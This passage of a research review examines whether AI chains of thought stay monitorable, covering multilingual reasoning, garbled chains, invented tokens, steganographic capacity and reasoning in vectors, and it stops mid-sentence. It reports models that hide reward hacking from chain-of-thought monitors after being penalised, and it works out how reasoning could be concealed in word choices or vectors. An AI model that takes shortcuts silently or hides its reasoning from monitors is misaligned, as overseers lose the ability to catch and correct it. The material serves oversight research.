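How much keeping a chain in one language hurts performance depends on the language and the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave open reasoning models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. In one condition, they asked the model to think in the language of the question. In the other, they also started the chain with a short sentence in that language to make sure the model used it. The table shows results for two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

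| Model and language | Share of chain in that language, when asked | Accuracy, when asked | Share of chain, with a first sentence | Accuracy, with a first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, French | 5% | 73% | 97% | 75% |
| 32 billion parameters, Yoruba | 20% | 28% | 94% | 25% |
| 7 billion parameters, Yoruba | 16% | 26% | 97% | 8% |

The larger model did no worse when reasoning in French, but the smaller one did far worse in Yoruba, a West African language with little text online. Its score of 8% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer.

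The larger model in the table got 78% of the English questions right but only 28% of the Yoruba ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't test monitors, but a similar model would probably be a poor monitor of chains of thought in Yoruba. Translating them into English first would help only to the extent that the translator was competent in Yoruba.

The same study cut chains short and inserted errors to test how much the answers depended on them. Answers depended on the chain more in other languages than in English, and less in larger models. If the trend with size continues, the largest models may rely less on the reasoning they write, and even a perfect translation would recover less of how they reached their answers.

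### Garbled text

One widely discussed measurement of garbled reasoning probably reflected a badly configured server more than the model. It comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, published in 2025 by a researcher who posts as Jozdien. Jozdien asked DeepSeek-R1 each of 100 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond three times, without the answer choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each chain of thought for illegibility. The average was 4.30, and 29.4% of the chains scored above 7.

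In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the same code on R1 rented from a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28, and no chain scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were readable, and GPT-4o had flagged them for things like repetition and dense chemical notation. Both companies seem to have compressed the model to the same numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

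The legible copy of R1 also gave better answers. It got 40.5% fully right and 28.8% wrong, compared with 36.6% and 40.3% for the original copy. The gap was widest on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, where the original copy was wrong 78% of the time and the legible copy 48%. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, we would expect the original copy to have given better answers.

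Jozdien replied that the evidence of a bad setup was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good support. But Jozdien argued that garbled text might still help a model reach the right answer, even if legible reasoning would help more. Jozdien had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness in an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. The blogger agreed that the new run didn't settle whether garbled text helps, because it hadn't tested how the model would do if it stopped writing once the text became garbled.

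According to nostalgebraist, the chains of thought of o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, typically start out odd but readable and soon drift into phrases like "vantage parted illusions". These phrases use real words in unusual ways, while R1's gibberish looked almost like tokens picked at random. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, from April 2026, also describes illegible reasoning in OpenAI models and reports that it is hard to reproduce in open models. This slows research, since those are the only models outsiders can experiment on freely.

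The same post warns about relying on language models to judge legibility. Jozdien had heard a similar criticism, that the grader gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead tests whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's chain. This is close to how monitoring would work in practice, because a company that wants to check every chain cheaply will use a monitor weaker than the model being checked.

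### Invented tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM train models to reason in symbols that mean nothing to people, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Their example problem asks for the distance from A to B, given that a car drives there at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour, returns at 80 km/h and takes four hours in all. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sets up the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and solves it in eight steps to get 120 km. In the abstract chain, it writes 13 invented tokens, starting with C, AE, F, and then gives the same answer.

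The researchers added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary of existing models. At first the tokens were useless, because the vectors that represented them were random. Training gave them a use in these stages:

1. The model sees a question, a written chain of thought, a string of invented tokens and the answer. The invented tokens can draw on the written chain through attention, but the answer can't. Anything in the chain that helps with the answer has to pass through the positions of the invented tokens.
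2. The researchers remove the written chain. The model produces its own string of invented tokens from the question alone, and they train it to give the right answer after that string. They go through the first two stages three times.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the strings that lead to good answers, with another language model as the judge. The model can write at most 128 invented tokens before it has to answer.

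The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on MATH-500 were as follows. The token counts include the answer.

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Answers only, with no chain | 85.8% | 394 |
| Identical pause tokens in place of a chain | 78.6% | 142 |
| Invented tokens, without reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 |
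| Invented tokens, with reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written chain, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

Invented tokens thus came within two points of a written chain at less than a tenth of the length. They did much better than pause tokens, which are filler and carry no results forward. The content of the invented chain also mattered. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting it off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%.

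MATH-500 is a weak test of long hidden reasoning, however, because the model that learned from answers alone already got 85.8%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition that needs more working, the model with invented tokens scored 24.4%, against 25.6% with a written chain. But it produced 3,438 tokens per problem, and at most 128 could be invented, so nearly all of its output was ordinary text after the abstract part. The method seems to have shortened the readable working on the hardest problems, but not replaced it.

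Each invented token can carry little information. One chosen from a set of 64 can carry at most 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, so a full chain of 128 holds at most 768 bits. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry up to 17 bits. But invented tokens greatly increase opaque serial depth. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, invented symbols aren't readable, so the count of steps no longer restarts at each token. If the 60-layer model with 5,160 steps per pass wrote 128 invented tokens before its answer, it would run 129 passes, or about 666,000 steps, to produce its first readable token.

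Ramji and colleagues found that, after training, the model used a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. They take this as a sign of a learned reasoning language, but it is weak evidence because many processes unrelated to meaning produce the same pattern. They suggest that monitors could analyse the tokens, but leave finding out what the tokens mean to future work.

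### How rewards change the text

When training rewards only correct answers, the model's reasoning text can drift towards whatever helps it reach them, as in the switches between Chinese and English. Habits from pretraining slow this drift. Such rewards give the model no reason to hide anything.

A length penalty rewards a model for shorter reasoning even when the answer is no better. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A correct chain of 3,000 tokens then earns 0.7, while one of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. The model can save tokens by avoiding dead ends, which doesn't make the text harder to follow, or by dropping explanations and connecting words that a person needs but the model doesn't. Even when the shorter text is clear, it may give a monitor less information.

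Penalising what the chain contains is riskier, because it rewards a model for leaving out what the developer penalises. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2025, reported that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by reading the chains of a frontier model in training. Reward hacking is when a model gets its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A developer could use such a monitor to subtract points whenever the chain mentions a hack. But models trained under this penalty can learn to write innocent-looking chains while they continue to cheat. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced this result on open models after earlier demonstrations inside companies.

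### Google's accidental penalty

Google later found that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant only to discourage shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. Because the grader could see the reasoning, a model that openly discussed a shortcut was more likely to lose reward than one that took it silently.

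Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the chain of thought, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

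Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled. This calculation is rough because features that suggest hacking are not confirmed hacks.

Someone who read only the chains of thought would have seen much less talk of hacking and might have concluded that the problem was going away, when it was getting worse. This kind of error is hard to notice because the usual warning sign, a model writing about cheating, becomes rarer.

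In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the chain, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, rather than the model simply writing less as training went on. But we can't infer from one comparison between small runs how large the effect would be in a full-scale run. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

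Hiding the chain from the grader removes only some of the pressure on it to look harmless. Drori and colleagues showed this in their 2025 paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, in which they penalised only models' final outputs. The chains still became less informative, for two reasons. First, a model that learns to make its output look harmless may do the same in its chain, since the same weights produce both. Second, a harmless-looking chain makes a harmless-looking output more likely, because the output depends on the chain. Attempts with such chains therefore earn more reward, and training reinforces the whole attempt, including the chain.

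The researchers used separate models for the chain and the output to stop the habit from spreading. They also let the penalty adjust only the output tokens, so that training would not reinforce harmless-looking chains. These changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

Like a penalty on mentions of hacking, a language-consistency reward acts directly on the chain of thought, but it is less worrying. A model can satisfy it by writing the same thoughts in one language, so omitting thoughts earns no extra reward. The reward lowers accuracy, but that loss is easy to measure, unlike a loss of honesty in the chain.

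### What steganographic reasoning would require

A chain of thought can hold a hidden message only where the model could have worded it differently. After "23 − 20 =", only 3 is correct, so writing it gives the next forward pass no information beyond the answer. When two wordings fit equally well, the choice between them can carry one extra bit.

If one token in ten offers such a choice, a chain of 10,000 tokens has room for 1,000 hidden bits, enough to store 125 characters of plain text. The five cups that a model has to track can stand in 120 different orders, and recording one order takes 7 bits. The model would therefore need 70 tokens of innocent prose to pass on a single order. Over the whole chain, it could secretly follow about 140 instructions, compared with thousands in plain text.

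The actual number of free choices varies with subject and writing style, and mathematics probably offers fewer than casual discussion. The limit is also not absolute, because stored keys and values give information a second, restricted route between passes. Even within the limit, a model could hide a short plan in a long chain of thought.

Random sampling makes it harder to hide reasoning in word choices, because a model that needs a particular wording has to make it almost certain. Word choices that would normally vary between attempts would then be suspiciously consistent. The model could let the wording vary somewhat and repeat the hidden information to correct errors, but this would use up even more of its few spare bits.

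The model also needs a code that it can both write and read. It doesn't need a second model, because the same weights do both, but training has to produce the two skills together. Varying the wording to match a hidden result earns no reward until later passes use the variation, and the model can't learn to use it until the wording varies. Trial and error may rarely find both skills at once. Pfau and colleagues had a similar difficulty with filler tokens, which their model learned to use only after training on suitable worked examples.

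Plain reasoning also carries far more information for less effort than a code does, so a model has little reason to hide its reasoning in a code unless training penalises the content of its chain of thought. Even then, the easiest response is usually to leave something out. The model in Google's run could decide to take a shortcut without writing that down, because the decision needed little reasoning. A model would benefit from learning a code only if the penalised reasoning were too long to do without writing.

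### The evidence on steganography

Most models have little control over their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to reason only 5% of the time. One such instruction was to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't avoid one word on request seems unlikely to keep up a code throughout its reasoning. But the test measures how well models follow instructions, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to do something it can't do when asked.

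Models also differ in how well they can control their chain of thought. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the company had "not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning". It concludes that the risk of Astra evading its monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, because if Astra can't hide reasoning in its text, it can keep secret only what it can work out without writing. The argument is sound if Astra can't hide reasoning this way, but the evidence for that depends on how good OpenAI's search was.

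Critics answer that not having seen steganography is weak evidence that Astra can't do it, because successful steganography looks like ordinary text. The result is informative only to the extent that OpenAI's tests would have found a code if there had been one. The company gives the example of reasoning hidden in "ordinary and seemingly unrelated text". A hidden message would be harder to spot in a relevant and sensible chain of thought, because text unrelated to the task would at least look out of place.

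Steganography is less likely because ordinary prose can carry little hidden information, a code is hard to learn and models lack a reason to learn one. These are stronger grounds for doubting that Astra reasons this way than the fact that nobody has seen it, because they don't depend on anyone's ability to spot it. They would weaken if developers penalised what models write, trained them for much longer or let them write much longer chains of thought.

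A better test is to have another model reword each part of the chain before the first model continues, then check whether the first model still reaches the right answer. Rewording would keep the ordinary meaning but remove a code hidden in the choice of words. A fall in accuracy would be a warning sign, although a clumsy rewrite could also cause one. In a related experiment, He and colleagues shuffled the sentences in open models' chains and found no loss of accuracy. That is evidence against a code in the order of those models' sentences, but a code in their choice of words could have survived the shuffling.

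## Reasoning passed on as vectors instead of words

A model that passes itself vectors can pass on much more information than one that hides a code in ordinary prose, because the code has to fit into a few spare word choices, while the vectors don't have to look like English. Some models that use this kind of latent reasoning replace written steps with vectors, some send their activations through the same layers again, and some pass on a vector alongside every word they write.

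### How much a vector can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. (The match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence.) Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe the token as a narrow channel between one pass and the next, because sampling reduces the final vector to a single token.

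A model can use only a small part of the vector's capacity. Many of the vector's bits are in digits too fine to matter, since a network that reacted to every tiny change in its input would be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed one model's stored keys and values with errors of about 1%, the model still ranked the same next token first at 99.88% of positions. If a model could rely only on whether each of the 8,192 numbers was positive or negative, the vector would still carry 8,192 bits, about 480 times as much as a token.

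The numbers in a vector also depend on each other, and the final vector of a language model mostly encodes a prediction of the next token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google model that passes itself a vector for every position in its text. When the researchers reduced each vector to the eight most likely tokens and their probabilities, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Naming eight tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes at most 136 bits, plus some more for the probabilities. This is how much one model currently needs, and training could teach a model to put more information in each vector.

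A model can continue an unreadable computation from one pass to the next even with invented tokens that carry 6 bits each, so opaque serial depth doesn't depend on the larger capacity of a vector. A vector also lets the model carry over many intermediate results at once, or several possible next steps without picking one.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Instead of sampling a token and reading that token's vector e as its next input, the model reads its own final vector h. With three latent steps, the inputs after the question are

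e(start), h₁, h₂, h₃, e(end).

Here h₁ is the final vector from the pass that takes the start marker as input, h₂ is the final vector from the pass that takes h₁ as input, and h₃ is computed from h₂ in the same way. After the end marker, the model goes back to writing tokens.

Nobody can write example vectors for a model to imitate, so the researchers began with written chains and removed them gradually. For the problem about the cafeteria's apples, the stages would look like this:

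1. The model trains on the question, the steps "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", and the answer.
2. Two vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write "3 + 6 = 9" and the answer after them.
3. Four vectors replace both steps, and the model learns to write only the answer.

Training scores the model only on the text that remains. A vector therefore doesn't have to represent the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict the text that follows. Gradients can flow back through the vectors, so training adjusts each one according to how it affected the model's predictions of the later text.

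Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with six vectors per problem on GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. They used school mathematics questions from GSM8K and logic puzzles from ProsQA, in which the model must find a path through links such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

| What the model had between question and answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| A written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors, with staged training (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
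| Identical pause tokens, with staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors, without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Nothing, trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On GSM8K, models that reasoned in vectors scored ten points higher than models given pause tokens and the same training, which is good evidence that the vectors' content helped. They still scored lower than models that wrote out a chain of thought.

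Coconut beats written reasoning on ProsQA, but nearly all of the gain comes from its staged training, since a model trained in the same stages without vectors reached 95.5%. The puzzles are therefore poor evidence that reasoning in vectors is better than reasoning in words. The researchers explain Coconut's advantage as a form of search. When they made the model write its next step after one vector, it spread its probability over several possible links rather than concentrating it on one.

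Each vector adds a full forward pass to the opaque serial depth. With six vectors, the 60-layer model from earlier would run seven passes of 5,160 steps each, or 36,120 steps in total, before its first readable token. With 1,000 vectors, it would run more than 5 million steps.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept Coconut's way of passing vectors on, with a small extra network that adjusts each vector before the next pass, but they replaced the stages with a single round of training. In this method, called self-distillation, one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write a chain of thought, then "The answer is:" and the answer. As the student, it gets the same question, computes six vectors and goes straight to "The answer is:". Training minimises

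α × (teacher's errors) + β × (student's errors) + γ × (mismatch at the colon),

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The mismatch is the average absolute difference, over all layers, between the teacher's and the student's activations at the colon after "is". By then the teacher has read its whole chain and is about to answer, so its activations contain the results of the reasoning. The student learns to reach similar activations by way of its vectors. Gradients from the mismatch affect only the student's side, so the teacher doesn't drift towards the student.

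The researchers left the last step out of the teacher's written chain so that the teacher couldn't copy the answer from it. Copying would have left less of the reasoning in the teacher's activations at the colon.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% the same model scored with a written chain. With a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% with a written chain and 30.9% with no chain. The gap between vectors and written chains was wider in the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The written chains were very short, containing only calculations such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2", so the six vectors had little text to replace. When the chains included explanations in English, the Llama model scored 49.7% with vectors and 54.1% with text.

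CODI's opaque serial depth grows in the same way as Coconut's, by one pass for each vector.

### Looped transformers

Coconut and CODI add passes between words. A looped transformer does more work within each pass by sending its activations through the same layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It computes the next token as follows:

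- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

P is two layers that turn the text x into vectors e. R is a block of four layers that the model applies r times. Each pass takes the current state s and the original e as input. C is the last two layers, which turn the final state into a probability p for each token. Huginn has eight different layers, but with 32 loops it applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32 so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

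With 32 loops, Huginn solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems when it also wrote out its steps. With one loop it solved none, but it had rarely been trained with a single loop. A matched model trained without loops is a fairer comparison. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0% of the problems and the matched model solved 1.8%, though the looped model used far more computation per token.

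Looping multiplies opaque serial depth by the number of loops. If the 60-layer model went through all its layers four times, each token would take 4 × 5,160 = 20,640 steps. That is more than Sheffield and colleagues found in any open model that reasons in text. At the recent growth rate, ordinary models would need about seven years to become four times as deep. But a company can also use loops to save memory, and running 60 layers twice instead of storing 120 different ones leaves the depth the same.

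However much a looped model writes, its depth doesn't grow much, because the count of steps still restarts at every token. Two of the efficiency measures that Geiping and colleagues tried would remove this limit:

- The loops share stored keys and values. The first loop at a new token can then read what the last loop computed at an earlier token.
- Each token starts from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two loops per token on average.

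In both cases, late results can return to the beginning of the computation without becoming text, so depth grows with every token. Over 10,000 tokens, the depth of the 60-layer model with four loops could rise from 20,640 steps to about 200 million. A change that engineers make to save memory could therefore affect oversight more than the decision to use loops.

Several newer models use loops, running the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, according to Raschka, who writes about model architectures. Its developers found that a third pass brought too little benefit to justify the extra computation. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. OpenAI hasn't confirmed a press report that GPT-6 Astra also uses loops.

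*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan et al., 2026) reviews a new way to train Ouro, a looped model, by reinforcement learning. The new method uses the reward to improve the model's predictions after every loop, while the usual method improves only those after the last loop. Ouro scored 86.0% on MATH-500 with the new method and 71.6% with the usual one. It could write up to 2,048 tokens in both cases, so the result shows a better way to train looped models but doesn't show that loops can replace written steps.

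### Full-bandwidth transformers

A model can also pass itself vectors while it writes ordinary text. In Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, the model samples a token as usual, but its next input combines that token's vector eₜ with the final vector hₜ₋₁ from the pass that produced it:

uₜ = (A hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(B eₜ).

A and B are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The hidden vector provides the content, and the token scales parts of it up or down. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

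Wang and colleagues write that their design increases the total serial depth of writing a text by at most a constant factor. That is correct, but the opaque part of that depth grows far more. If the 60-layer model used this design and wrote 10,000 tokens, the vector would carry results past each token, so the count of opaque steps would no longer restart there. The opaque depth would be about 51.6 million steps instead of 5,160, even though people could still read the model's whole chain of thought.

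The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models and then taught them to follow instructions. The table compares a full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens with ordinary transformers. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by the share of problems a model would solve at least once in three attempts.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
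| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on, prompt read twice | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The rows with feedback on and off use the same weights, so the improvement of one to four points comes from the vectors. The comparison with ordinary models is harder to interpret, because training the full-bandwidth model took as much computation as training an ordinary one on 600 billion tokens, and the researchers didn't train an ordinary model of that size on that many. Some of the full-bandwidth model's lead over the 400-billion-token model may come from the extra computation.

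Before instruction training, full-bandwidth models often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as we would expect if the vectors carried some of the reasoning. The effect was weaker after instruction training. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the training examples came from ordinary models that wrote out all their reasoning.

Other designs feed vectors back into different parts of the model. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes on the outputs of individual parts of layers as well as the final vector, which lets shallow layers directly use deeper results from the previous token. Here too, depth grows with the length of the text.

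### Text diffusion

DiffusionGemma, the model that Engels and colleagues studied, doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. At each revision, it predicts a probability for every possible token at every position. It keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with random ones. It also passes on a vector for each position,

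S = Σ pᵥ eᵥ,

which is the average of the vectors eᵥ for all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities pᵥ. If the model gives equal probability to "7" and "8", S lies halfway between them, although the canvas can show only one. When a canvas is finished, the model adds it to the text and starts another.

This model's depth depends mainly on whether people can read what it passes from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues used Google's automatic calculator, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with the 5,160 steps of the 60-layer example.

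| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

Depth grows with the number of revisions, but the last ratio is less than 48 because each revision takes 12,435 steps, fewer than a full pass of Gemma 4. Another 11,136 steps happen only once. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make it eight to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

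The case for the lower figure is that DiffusionGemma works just as well when each vector holds only eight tokens and their probabilities, and that those tokens are often guesses at the final text. Sheffield and colleagues' rule gives the higher figure because it doesn't count blends of several tokens as readable. Under the same rule, diffusion models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA and Dream, are about as shallow as ordinary models.

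Engels and colleagues' test of the finished model is better evidence about today's DiffusionGemma than a rule designed for use before training. But the result may not hold for a successor, because the researchers warn that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes might make the vectors much harder to read.

### Training that has to wait for the previous step

The main practical obstacle to latent reasoning has been slow training. When an ordinary model trains on a page of text, every token is already known, so the model can process all the positions at once. If each position also needs the final vector from the one before, the model has to go through the page one token at a time. Coconut has this problem on a small scale, since using six vectors requires seven passes in a row for every training example. Using 1,000 vectors would require 1,001.

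Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback so that training could still run in parallel. The first pass over a page ignores the feedback and processes all positions at once. The second does the same, but gives each position the final vector that its left-hand neighbour had in the first pass, and the third uses the vectors from the second. After k passes, a vector can influence positions up to k − 1 tokens later, so three passes train the model to use feedback over a distance of only two tokens. The researchers used ordinary training for the first 75% of the run and added the extra passes only after that.

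On four written solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes gave nearly the same keys and values as running the model one token at a time, and further passes changed little. This suggests the trained model does much less hidden serial work than its design allows. Three passes of the 60-layer model would take about 15,500 steps, compared with about 2.2 million for 420 passes in a row. Longer training, or reinforcement learning on problems that need long serial computation, might teach a model to use more of the available depth.

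### Keeping the computation stable

A model that takes its own vectors as input can also magnify small errors. Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, repeated mixing between positions made the vectors identical, so the model predicted the same thing at every point in the text. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and 32 loops worked no better than one. Geiping and colleagues fixed these problems by changing how the model rescales its activations and by training it more slowly.

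Full-bandwidth models trained with at most two passes similarly became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept the model's predictions steady through 30 rounds of feedback, and in a further test they were similarly stable over 1,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues don't know why so little extra training is enough, and some schedules that used less compute still failed.

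### Learning without written examples

Coconut needed written chains of thought to learn what to compute. Without the staged training, it did slightly worse on GSM8K than a model trained only on answers. This would be a serious limit if latent reasoning were needed for problems whose steps no one had written out. Looped and full-bandwidth transformers avoid this limit because they learn to use their vectors while predicting the next token of ordinary text.

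Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt. It compares several attempts at the same problem, and an ordinary model's attempts differ because it samples its tokens. Coconut and CODI compute their vectors without sampling, so repeated attempts produce identical vectors. A full-bandwidth model does sample tokens, but it has a different problem. Developers often train on attempts by an earlier version of a model and need to know how likely the current version is to write the same text. Calculating this exactly requires recomputing the current version's vectors one token at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the old vectors or approximating the new ones with a few parallel passes, but they haven't tested either in reinforcement learning. Looped models avoid this problem if they start afresh at each token, and the results with Ouro show that reinforcement learning can work well for them.

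### Costs and gains at larger sizes

Looping saves the memory needed to store weights, but not computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds the delay of another pass through the shared layers and normally needs its own stored keys and values. Doubling Huginn's loops from 16 to 32 raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 64.7% to 65.2%, according to Le and colleagues. In a separate speed test, the same change cut its speed from 380 tokens per second to 201.

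Whether looping is worthwhile depends on the alternative. One experiment that Le and colleagues review compared models that trained on the same amount of text and applied 24 layers per token. A model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for one with 24 different layers, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. Compared with the model with 24 different layers, the mathematics score was 0.9 points lower for eight layers run three times, 0.5 points higher for six layers run four times, and 4.5 points lower for four layers run six times. Every looped model did better than a model that ran the same number of different layers only once.

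*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a similar split in earlier research. Loops help when models have the same number of parameters and the same training data, but more looping makes results worse when researchers hold depth fixed and choose the best combination of model size and data. A company short of memory therefore has a stronger reason to use loops than one that can add more layers.

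Nearly all the published experiments used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied Coconut and CODI to a model with 4 billion parameters, Huginn has 3.5 billion, and the full-bandwidth models have 1 billion. DiffusionGemma is larger, with 26 billion, but Engels and colleagues studied its transparency and didn't test whether its vectors made it reason better. We can't infer from these results how much latent reasoning would help a frontier model. The lack of public evidence at that size is only weak evidence against a benefit, since a company that found a large one might keep it secret. Full-bandwidth transformers take almost no extra compute to run, so even a gain of a few points could make them attractive if it held up in bigger models.

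## Long hidden computation with occasional English summaries

A model that reasons in vectors could stop occasionally to summarize its progress in English. It could take 500 latent steps, write a few sentences, and go back to vectors. If it were repairing a large program, it might write after the first stretch that the crash comes from the date parser, and after the second that the new parser works. These summaries would be far shorter than a full chain of thought and would probably read well. How much they limit the model's hidden computation depends on what information the model keeps when it returns to latent reasoning.

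### Where the idea comes from

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, comes close to this arrangement. In March 2027, its fictional company builds Agent-3, which passes vectors back to its own early layers and also stores its long-term memory as vectors. Researchers can no longer read a chain of thought, so they have to ask the model to "translate and summarize its thoughts" or study the vectors with limited tools. Agent-3 writes these summaries on request rather than on a schedule, and the story never requires it to continue from a summary alone. By September, its successor, Agent-4, uses vectors that are as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's are for people, so Agent-3 can't interpret them for the researchers.

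According to the scenario, it is also possible that the AIs automating AI research will still think in mostly faithful English, which would probably make bad goals much easier to notice.

Forum users had discussed a related problem a few months earlier, soon after Coconut came out. Coconut can switch from vectors to English partway through a problem, but the English may not match the computation done in vectors. A model might also be able to tell when it is writing English and make only that part look good. In later forum discussion, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defined neuralese as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence" and noted that no such model yet worked at scale. Under that definition, whether a model's reasoning counts as neuralese depends partly on whether its summaries interrupt the chain or merely accompany it.

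### Bottleneck or report

Suppose the software deletes all the model's vectors each time the model writes a summary. The next stretch of computation then starts with only the text of the task and the summaries so far. This makes each summary an interpretable bottleneck, since the model has to work out again anything it found but didn't write down.

If the vectors continue alongside the text, the summary is only a report. The model may never use it, and the opaque path continues as it would without a summary. Sheffield and colleagues also treat the readable text of a full-bandwidth transformer as a report that the model may not use.

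Researchers can find out which design a model uses by editing its summaries, but not by reading them alone. Suppose the model is tracking the five cups from earlier and its summary gives their current order. A researcher swaps two cups in the text before the model continues. If the summary is a bottleneck, a model that tracks the cups correctly will end with those two cups swapped. If the summary is a report, the model can ignore the edit and continue from the order in its vectors.

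To make the summary a bottleneck, the software has to delete the last vector and the keys and values stored during the hidden steps, since later passes could use them. It also has to delete the summary's own keys and values, because the model computed them while it still had access to the hidden steps. The software then processes the summary again as plain text. A memory bank of vectors like Agent-3's would bypass this bottleneck.

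### A summary every 500 steps

Suppose the 60-layer model, which performs up to 5,160 operations in a row per pass, takes 10,000 latent steps and writes a summary after every 500. It writes 20 summaries in all. If each one is a bottleneck, the longest hidden path is

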